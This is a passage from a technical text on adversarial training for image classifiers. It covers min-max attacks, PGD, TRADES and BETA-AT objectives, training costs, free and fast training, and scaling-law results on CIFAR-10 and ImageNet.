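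$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big( q_i - \frac{1}{K} \Big)^2.$$

The last term is a penalty of strength $\gamma$ that keeps the weights closer to equal. Without it, the maximisation would put all the weight on the single hardest model and could switch abruptly between models. The algorithm alternates between one projected gradient step on the change $\delta$ and one on the weights. Like adversarial training, this is a min-max problem, but the parameters of every model stay fixed and the output is an altered input.

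With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.2, the averaging attack fooled four MNIST models at once on 48.17% of images, and the min-max attack did so on 90.16%. Two of the models had accuracies of 41% and 35% under the averaging attack, but 7% and 6% under the min-max attack. The other two, which were easier to fool, were less than two percentage points more accurate under the min-max attack.

The same formula covers one change applied to several images, or one that must still work after flipping, cropping and changes in brightness. The gains in these cases were smaller. For pairs of CIFAR-10 images and a GoogLeNet classifier, the better attack raised the share of pairs in which one change fooled the model on both images from 72.5% to 77.8%. For groups of ten, it raised the share fooled on all ten from 0.4% to only 2.4%.

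## Building the attack into training

The attacks described so far leave the model's parameters unchanged. In adversarial training, the developer runs the same attacks and uses the altered inputs to update the parameters. Each update makes the earlier altered inputs out of date, so the developer has to attack the model again before the next update.

### The training loop

Adversarial training adds an attack to the ordinary training loop:

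1. Draw a small group of labelled examples, called a batch.
2. Attack some or all of them, holding the network's current parameters fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked inputs with their original labels. Some versions add the loss on unaltered inputs.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters, as if the attacked inputs were ordinary data, and take one step against it.
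5. Discard the attacked inputs and go back to the first step.

The attack must use the current parameters because the "min" comes before the "max" in the formula, so the developer chooses parameters first and the attacker responds to them. A developer who attacked a network once and then trained on those fixed images would be solving an easier problem, in which the attacker must commit first. The trained network could then have adversarial examples that never appeared in its training data. Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of min-max problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied it from 1939. The formulation is attractive because a small enough worst loss on an input guarantees that no permitted change to that input can make the model err.

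The training attack can be fairly short. Mądry and colleagues used one random starting point per image, because the training loop returns to each image many times and picks a new starting point each time. A better search still helps. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) trained two MNIST networks, one with 10-step PGD and one with a version that starts each step large and halves it until the loss rises enough. Under ordinary PGD, robust accuracy was 87.33% for the first network and 88.71% for the second. Under the improved attack, the figures were 86.09% and 88.00%, a wider gap, as one would expect if the second network is really more robust. Choosing each step this way takes several extra loss computations, so Xiong and Hsieh then trained a recurrent network with 120 parameters to propose the steps.

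Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet. Networks trained at one fixed $\epsilon$ became robust only to that $\epsilon$, so they drew a new one at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They trained on unaltered images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 updates, which let them reuse one partly trained model in many experiments. Delaying the attacked images further, up to 40,000 updates, lowered accuracy under large perturbations by as much as 4 percentage points. Their network used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the batch, and they found it important to put attacked and unaltered images in the same batch.

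### One update by hand

The three-input logistic model from the previous section has weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and offset 0. It gives the input $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$, whose label is $+1$, a score of 1.0. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, FGSM changes this input to $x' = (0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$. The score falls to $-0.05$, so the model misclassifies it. Suppose the developer takes one training step on this example, with a learning rate (the number that multiplies the gradient) of 0.5 and the offset held at 0.

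For an input $x$ with label $+1$ and score $s$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $-\sigma(-s)\,x$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. A gradient descent step therefore adds a multiple of the input to the weights.

- A clean step uses $x$. Since $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$, it adds $0.134 \times (0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$, and the weights become $(2.067, -0.973, 0.554)$.
- An adversarial step uses $x'$. Since $\sigma(0.05) = 0.512$, it adds $0.256 \times (0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$, and the weights become $(2.051, -0.872, 0.526)$.
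- An equal mix averages the two gradients, and the weights become $(2.059, -0.922, 0.540)$.

The attacker then attacks each new model. No weight has changed sign, so the best attack is the same as before.

| Model | Score on $x$ | Sum of absolute weights | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.0000 | 3.5000 | −0.0500 |
| After a clean step | 1.0605 | 3.5941 | −0.0177 |
| After an equal mix | 1.0610 | 3.5214 | +0.0046 |
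| After an adversarial step | 1.0615 | 3.4488 | +0.0269 |

All three steps raise the clean score to about 1.06. The clean step leaves the worst-case score below zero, at −0.018, so the attack still works. The equal mix raises it to +0.005 and the adversarial step to +0.027, so both resulting models answer correctly under attack.

The difference comes from the sum of the absolute weights, the $L_1$ norm $\|w\|_1 = \sum_i |w_i|$. For an input with label $y$, the loss depends only on $y(w \cdot x + b)$, and falls as this number rises. The best attack moves each input by the full $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction, which lowers this number by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. This gives a closed form for the adversarial loss:

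$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) = \log\!\Big(1 + e^{\,\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\Big).$$

A developer could train this model adversarially without running an attack, because there is no perturbation left to search for. Goodfellow and colleagues published the formula in 2014, but their printed version also multiplies the norm by $y$, which is correct only for the label $+1$.

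The difference between the two steps in the table comes mostly from the norm term in the formula. The clean step raised the score by 0.0605 but also increased the norm by 0.094, which lowered the score under attack by $0.3 \times 0.094 = 0.028$. The adversarial step raised the score by about as much and lowered the norm by 0.051, which added 0.015 to the score under attack. It lowers the norm because the attacked input is $x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. Adding a multiple of this to the weights adds a multiple of $x$ and also moves every weight towards zero, here by $0.256 \times 0.3 = 0.077$.

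$L_1$ regularisation also keeps weights small, by adding a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss, but it keeps pushing them towards zero however well the model performs. In the adversarial loss the norm sits inside the logarithm, so the push fades once the model classifies attacked inputs correctly by a wide margin. The factor that was 0.512 in the example would be 0.007 at a worst-case score of 5. This difference mattered in practice for Goodfellow and colleagues, whose MNIST networks trained well adversarially at $\epsilon = 0.25$. An $L_1$ penalty on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left a network stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but brought no benefit.

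Deep networks have no such closed form, but adversarial training can simplify their weights too. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold, so brightening a dark pixel slightly has no effect. The researchers then tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled them on every test image.

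### Why the gradient at the attacked input is the right one

The fourth step of the loop treats the attacked input as fixed, although the worst input depends on the parameters and may change when they do. One might therefore expect the correct gradient to include an extra term for this change. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that this term is zero for FGSM, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. They also tried attacks for which the term is not zero, but these improved the model less.

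Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the extra term is unnecessary if the attack finds the true maximum. Write the worst loss on one example as $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$. The theorem requires the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ to be compact (closed and bounded, for changes to an image), the loss to be differentiable in $\theta$, and its gradient to vary continuously with $\theta$ and $\delta$. If exactly one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

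$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y).$$

Intuitively, the loss is flat in $\delta$ near a maximum. When $\theta$ shifts slightly, the best $\delta$ may shift too, but the gain from following it is too small to affect the slope. If the maximum is at a corner of the permitted set, as in the logistic example, the best $\delta$ usually doesn't move at all. The closed form, which already includes the attacker's reaction, confirms this. Its gradient with respect to $w$ is $\sigma(0.05) \, (\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w) - x) = -0.512 \times (0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$, exactly what the loop computes at $x'$.

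If several changes tie for the maximum, the theorem gives only the slope in each direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \sup_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all tied changes. Mądry and colleagues conclude that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. This goes too far. Take a single parameter $\theta$, a change $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the function $\theta\delta$ in place of the loss. Its maximum over $\delta$ is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ ties, and the gradient at $\delta = 1$ is 1, so their rule says to lower $\theta$. But lowering $\theta$ from zero raises $|\theta|$. A step that helps against one worst input can hurt against another.

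Exact ties are probably rare in a large network, but near-ties may be common. In the experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, PGD ended at many different points with almost the same loss. Training steps also have a finite size, so an update can remove one of these maxima and raise a neighbouring one.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks break two more of the theorem's assumptions. First, rectified linear units and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values) create kinks in the loss, where it has no gradient. They argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training should never land exactly on one. Second, the local maxima that PGD finds may not be global. They argue that the theorem can still be applied to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The training step then lowers the worst loss within that region, but it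 may not lower the loss on a worse input elsewhere.

The loss on attacked images also fell steadily during the training runs, which shows that the gradients are useful for lowering the loss that PGD finds. PGD may still have become worse at finding high losses, so the finished model needs separate tests.

### How much weight to give attacked inputs

Many training objectives are versions of one combined loss, with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the unaltered inputs:

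$$\alpha \, L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \alpha) \, L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{clean}} + (1 - \alpha)\,(L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{clean}}).$$

In the form on the right, the developer minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on the extra loss that the attack causes. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary training, and setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the pure min-max problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ with FGSM. They didn't tune this value because their first guess worked well enough. On MNIST, the error rate of their maxout network under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained similar networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size. Moving every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random left the FGSM error rate at 86.2%, and drawing each change uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ left it at 90.4%. Because random changes mostly cancel out, most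 noisy images are barely harder to classify than the originals.

The combined loss also improved accuracy on ordinary digits. The original network's error on them fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.78% with it. The 17.9% figure is best read as a historical result, because it measures resistance to the same one-step attack used in training.

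#### Weighted batches on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues gave the developer separate control over the number of attacked images and the weight of each. In a batch of $m$ images, they replaced $k$ with attacked versions, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{(m - k) + \lambda k} \Big( \sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{attacked}} L(\theta, x_i', y_i) \Big).$$

They chose $m = 32$, $k = 16$ and $\lambda = 0.3$. Half the images in each batch were attacked, but these made up only $4.8/20.8$, or 23%, of the total weight, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.77$. The attack took one step towards the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. The next table shows accuracy as $k$ grew, with the weights calculated assuming $\lambda$ stayed at 0.3.

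| Attacked images per batch of 32 | Their share of the weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack, $\epsilon = 16/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first 4% of the weight, which did not reduce clean accuracy. Going from 16 attacked images to 32 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 percentage points and barely improved accuracy under attack. But these gains were against a weak attack. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked a network trained with their chosen settings using many steps at the same $\epsilon$, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. They also tried training on multi-step attacks, but this did not improve robustness, and they suggested that much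 larger models might be necessary.

#### Attacked inputs only

Mądry and colleagues set $\alpha = 0$ and trained on PGD alone. They compared the result on CIFAR-10, at $\epsilon = 8/255$, with the same network trained in two other ways:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
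| Attacked with 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, yet PGD fooled it every time. It had learned to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and achieved a robust accuracy of 45.8% under the hardest test, which the researchers called significant but "still far from satisfactory".

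Network size affected both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A version with layers one-tenth as wide reached 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% under 20-step PGD after the same training. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. Separating boxes around the data points takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points themselves.

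Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, returned to training on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples. Their *mixed-minibatch PGD* minimises $L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{clean}}$, with PGD as the attack. Apart from a factor of two, this is Goodfellow's 2014 loss with a stronger attack. They report that the mixture performed better than the pure min-max objective and helped preserve clean accuracy.

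On MNIST, the benefit of the mixed loss is hard to see. Their mixed-loss network had 98.5% clean accuracy and 93.2% under 40-step PGD, while Mądry and colleagues' network of the same type, trained on attacked images alone, had 98.8% and 93.2%. On ImageNet, the mixed loss raised accuracy under targeted white-box attacks from 0.7% for ordinary training to only 3.9%, with $\epsilon$ up to 16/255. These results suggest that the loss weights matter less than the attack used in training. Changing $\alpha$ trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, but replacing FGSM with PGD in CIFAR-10 training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 45.8%.

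### TRADES: penalising disagreement

The combined loss asks the network to give the correct label twice, once for the unaltered input and once for the attacked one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed to ask for the correct label on the unaltered input and for the same prediction on the attacked one. Their method, TRADES, minimises

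$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} D\big(p(x), \, p(x + \delta)\big) \Big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the network's list of label probabilities for $x$, and $D$ measures the disagreement between two such lists. Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for the weight $\beta$. They derive $D$ from a cross-entropy, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k / q_k)$ for two lists $p$ and $q$, which is zero only when they are identical.

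The attack also changes: it now searches for the largest disagreement, without using the label. Both the disagreement and its gradient are zero at $x$, so TRADES starts the attack from $x$ plus a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Kannan and colleagues' logit pairing had also penalised disagreement, measured as the distance between the two lists of logits, but its attack was still designed to raise the loss for the correct label.

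In the logistic example, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.731 on $x$ and 0.488 on $x'$. The KL divergence between these predictions is 0.123, and the attack raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.405. With $\beta = 6$, a value Zhang and colleagues often use, the TRADES penalty is 0.74. This is less than twice the penalty of 0.405 in the pure min-max objective, even though TRADES gives its penalty six times the weight.

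#### The reasoning behind the penalty

Zhang and colleagues start from an exact decomposition of the robust error, the share of inputs on which some permitted change produces a wrong answer:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. For two labels, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the robust error in which the clean loss controls the natural error and a disagreement penalty controls the boundary error. They also prove that no better bound of this form holds for every data distribution.

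Their training objective doesn't minimise this bound exactly. It leaves out a function that the theorem applies to the clean loss, relies on $\beta$ to make up for it, and extends the penalty from two labels to many by analogy. The theorem is a good reason to try the penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network is robust.

An artificial example shows what $\beta$ does at its extremes. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width $\epsilon$ whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes has a natural error of 0% and a robust error of 100%, since every input is within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. TRADES produces the first classifier as $\beta$ approaches zero and the second as $\beta$ grows without limit. The attacker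 in this example can change an input's correct label, which threat models for images try to rule out.

#### What the weight does in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of $\beta$ and attacked each result with 20-step PGD. These are five of them:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
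| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 percentage points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by another 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, an easier task tested with a small $\epsilon$ of 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

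With a larger network and $\beta = 6$, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. With $\beta = 1$, TRADES did better on both measures, at 88.6% and 49.1%.

Later results suggest that TRADES has a smaller advantage. Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with 10-step PGD and with TRADES, whose trade-off parameter they set to 5, and kept the best version from each run. TRADES had higher accuracy than PGD training under a 40-step PGD attack (47.8% versus 45.9%) but lower accuracy under Auto-PGD (43.3% versus 44.4%). At least part of its apparent gain therefore depends on the attack used to test it.

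Another practical advantage of TRADES is that its disagreement penalty doesn't use the correct label, so a developer can compute it on unlabelled images, which are usually much easier to collect. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines TRADES with unlabelled data, using the predictions of an ordinarily trained network in place of the missing labels.

### Should attacker and defender optimise the same function?

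In the min-max formula, the attacker raises the same loss that the developer lowers. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Robey and colleagues argue that this setup is right when the loss is the actual number of errors, but not when cross-entropy is used in its place. Their argument also appears as a chapter in Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

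Cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ whenever the model misclassifies an input, so it is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor. The developer can therefore limit the error by lowering the loss. But an attacker who raises the loss may not cause an error, because the loss can rise while the error stays at zero, as in the ten-label example of the previous section. When that happens, the developer updates the model on an input that was never an adversarial example.

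Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different functions. The developer still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker maximises the margin of the best wrong label:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y) \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \max_{k \neq y} \big[ z_k(x + \delta) - z_y(x + \delta) \big].$$

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose constraints contain another optimisation problem. The margin is positive exactly when the model errs, so an attacker who maximises the margin instead of the error will still find an error whenever one exists.

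BETA (best targeted attack) is the attack described in the previous section, which runs a separate search for each wrong label. BETA-AT is the usual training loop with BETA as its attack. BETA-AT uses only one of the searches for each image, which is wasteful, and Robey and colleagues suggest using a smooth average instead of choosing a single result.

Robey and colleagues go too far in claiming that the standard approach "voids all guarantees" on robustness. Any adversarial example has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2$, so if a developer drives the true worst loss over the permitted set below $\log 2$ for an image, that image has no adversarial examples, whichever function the attacker used. Their objection matters for images on which the worst loss stays above $\log 2$. CIFAR-10 has many such images, since even the most robust network they tested misclassified about 29% of the test images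 under attack. Neither approach has a guarantee when the search for the worst perturbation is approximate.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks and $\epsilon = 8/255$. They evaluated the best saved copy of each network, chosen using held-out data, and the last one.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best copy | Auto-PGD, best copy | 40-step PGD, best copy | 40-step PGD, last copy |
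|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 45.9% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 47.8% | 42.9% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.7% |

Among the best copies, BETA-AT with 10 steps was about as robust as PGD training and had 1.7 percentage points more clean accuracy, but it ran nine searches per image while PGD training ran one. With 20 steps, it was 0.9 points more robust than PGD training under Auto-PGD but had less clean accuracy. Giving the attacker the wrong objective seems to do standard training little harm on this dataset, as long as the developer stops training at the right time.

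The last copies differ more. The PGD-trained network lost 6.4 points between its best copy and its last, an effect called robust overfitting, while BETA-AT with 10 steps lost 0.2. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that cross-entropy attacks cause robust overfitting. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the last copy of the PGD-trained network scored 42.6% under Auto-PGD, a loss of only 1.7 points. Auto-PGD is normally the stronger attack, so that copy should have scored no higher under it than under 40-step PGD, where it scored 39.5%.

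## What adversarial training costs

Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training takes more computing time, needs larger networks and more data, and produces a model that makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Researchers have cut the computing time by a large factor, but they have found it harder to recover the lost accuracy and disagree about whether the loss is avoidable.

### Computing time

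Computing a gradient takes a forward pass of a batch through the network to get the loss, then a backward pass through the layers to get the slopes. An ordinary training update needs one gradient. A PGD attack needs a new gradient at each step because the input has changed, and the parameter update that follows needs one more. Training with a $K$-step attack therefore takes about $K + 1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, or 8 times as much for 7 steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule and also reports measured training times. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with 7-step PGD took 5,418 minutes, or 6.9 times as long.

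The rule slightly overestimates the compute needed because an attack step takes less than a parameter update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure compute in units of one forward pass. The backward pass of an ordinary update takes about 2 units, so the whole update takes 3. An attack step doesn't need parameter gradients, so its backward pass takes only 1 unit and the whole step takes 2. Seven attack steps and an update therefore take 17 units, or 5.7 times as much compute as an ordinary update. For TRADES with a 10-step attack, Bartoldson and colleagues get 27 units per update, which is 9 times as much as an ordinary update, while the simple rule predicts 11 times.

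A ninefold increase is manageable for CIFAR-10 but a serious obstacle for large datasets. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the two groups that had trained ImageNet networks on multi-step attacks by 2019 used 53 and 128 GPUs.

### Cheaper attacks in the training loop

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes the parameter gradient already goes through every layer, so it can also produce the image gradient with almost no extra computation. Ordinary training doesn't use the image gradient, but their "free" training uses both gradients from the same pass, one to update the parameters and the other to take an attack step.

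This gives only one attack step per pass, so the developer trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row. With $m = 8$, the images in a batch receive eight attack steps while the network receives eight updates. The developer divides the number of passes through the dataset by $m$ to keep the total number of updates the same as in ordinary training. The final perturbation from one batch is the starting point for the next, even though the images are different.

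| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m = 2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m = 4$ | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, $m = 8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, $m = 10$ | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With $m = 8$, free training matched PGD training on robustness in a seventh of the time, but lost about one percentage point of clean accuracy. Raising $m$ to 10 lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Repeating batches too often is harmful in itself. When Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches in ordinary training, without any attack, clean accuracy dropped sharply for large $m$.

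Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revisited FGSM. Networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained with it had 0% accuracy under PGD. Like FGSM, free training takes steps of the full size $\epsilon$, yet its networks are robust. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point explained the difference, since free training starts from a leftover perturbation and FGSM starts from the original image. They therefore started FGSM from a random point in the permitted set. Each update needs two gradients, one for the attack and one for the parameters, so training takes twice as much computation as ordinary training.

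They also borrowed two general speed-ups from a competition on fast training: a learning rate that rises and falls over a short run, and lower-precision arithmetic. The next table shows all three methods with these speed-ups, tested on CIFAR-10 with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

| Training method | Gradients per update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 2 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
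| Free, $m = 8$ | 1 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| 7-step PGD | 8 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

In Wong and colleagues' table, PGD training is 4.6 percentage points more robust than one-step training, although they describe one-step training as equally effective. One-step training does match the older published results, which came from networks trained without the speed-ups. The speed-ups also account for most of the time saved. PGD training took just over an hour with them, compared with about 80 hours for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training, which used a different network.

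One-step training is also fragile. Robust accuracy was 0% when the step was 16/255 instead of 10/255, or when the attack started at the original image. This sudden failure is covered in the next section. PGD is probably the better choice on a dataset of this size if the developer can spare the extra hour. The time saved matters more on ImageNet, where one-step training reached 43% robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 2/255$ in 12 hours and free training took 50 hours.

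*Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) saves time differently, by storing each image's perturbation and continuing from it on the next pass through the dataset. This works because attacks on one version of a network transfer well to a slightly later version. Free training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it to train its robust networks, and *SORA* (2026) compares a newer fast method with both free and FGSM training.

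### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues used MNIST to test how network size affects adversarial training. They started with a network with only 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Larger networks could be trained to a lower adversarial loss.

The smallest networks collapse to a single label because they are too small to separate the boxes of permitted images. Such a network can reach a lower adversarial loss by ignoring the image than by classifying most digits correctly and failing under attack, since a constant answer is right for about a tenth of the digits under any attack. A developer who sees this collapse should try a larger network or a smaller $\epsilon$ before concluding that the code is wrong.

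### How robustness grows with size, data and compute

Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects on a much larger scale. They trained WideResNets, a family of image networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. The real training set has only 50,000 images, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million artificial ones. They rated each generator by its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones; 0 is ideal. The FIDs of their seven sets of generated images ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65.

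They then fitted a formula for the loss $L$ of a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images with FID $F$. With some of the symbols changed, it is

$$L(N, D, F) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{u}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{v}.$$

Here $L$ is the TRADES loss, and every letter other than $L$, $N$, $D$ and $F$ is a constant fitted to the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. Worse images raise the last two terms.

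The formula also shows how to split a computing budget. Bartoldson and colleagues found that training takes about $7822\,N D$ arithmetic operations. Minimising $L$ for a fixed budget $C$ gives

$$N^* \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}.$$

For good artificial images, the best network size grows as compute to the power of about 0.48, and the best number of images as compute to the power of about 0.52. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore do best with a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images.

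Bartoldson and colleagues showed that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. With the same budget, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images was about one percentage point more robust. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples, had 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 73.7% under AutoAttack, where the previous record was about 71%.

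#### A ceiling near 90%

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images and unlimited compute. Getting close to that limit would take around $10^{30}$ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors.

Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, so the researchers looked for an independent explanation. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that the network got right, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

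Some of the attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. On 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, for instance because the attack had turned one animal into a recognisable picture of another. The threat model assumes that a change of 8/255 cannot alter the correct label, which is false for the invalid images. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

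The match between the predicted ceiling and the human figure is suggestive, but the human study is small and its participants were not independent. People also made mistakes on the unaltered versions of these images, where they scored about 25 percentage points higher than on the attacked ones. This implies that roughly a third of the human shortfall would have existed without any attack. The attacks were designed to fool the network, so the 90.5% figure is weak evidence of how people would do against attacks designed to fool people.

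#### Ordinary training on more data

Collecting more data without any adversarial training helps much less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Almost none had been adversarially trained. The attacks were large, visible changes made without access to the model, such as overlaid geometric patterns, blur and changes of artistic style, so the results don't measure robustness inside a small $L_\infty$ ball.

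On average, attack success fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. The fitted attack success rate falls from about 36% for the smallest training set to 23% for the largest, which is 18,000 times bigger. Larger models also tended to have larger training sets, so the modest decline with data partly reflects model size. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and two models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

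Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ResNet-50 networks further on a dataset in which half the images carried geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns of other shapes but not to patterns in other colours. Adversarial training tends to protect against the kind of change used in training, so a developer has to repeat the whole process for each new kind.

### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

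Papers on adversarial training usually report the clean accuracy of the robust model but not that of an ordinary model, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the model lost through adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. The newest of these models date from 2024.

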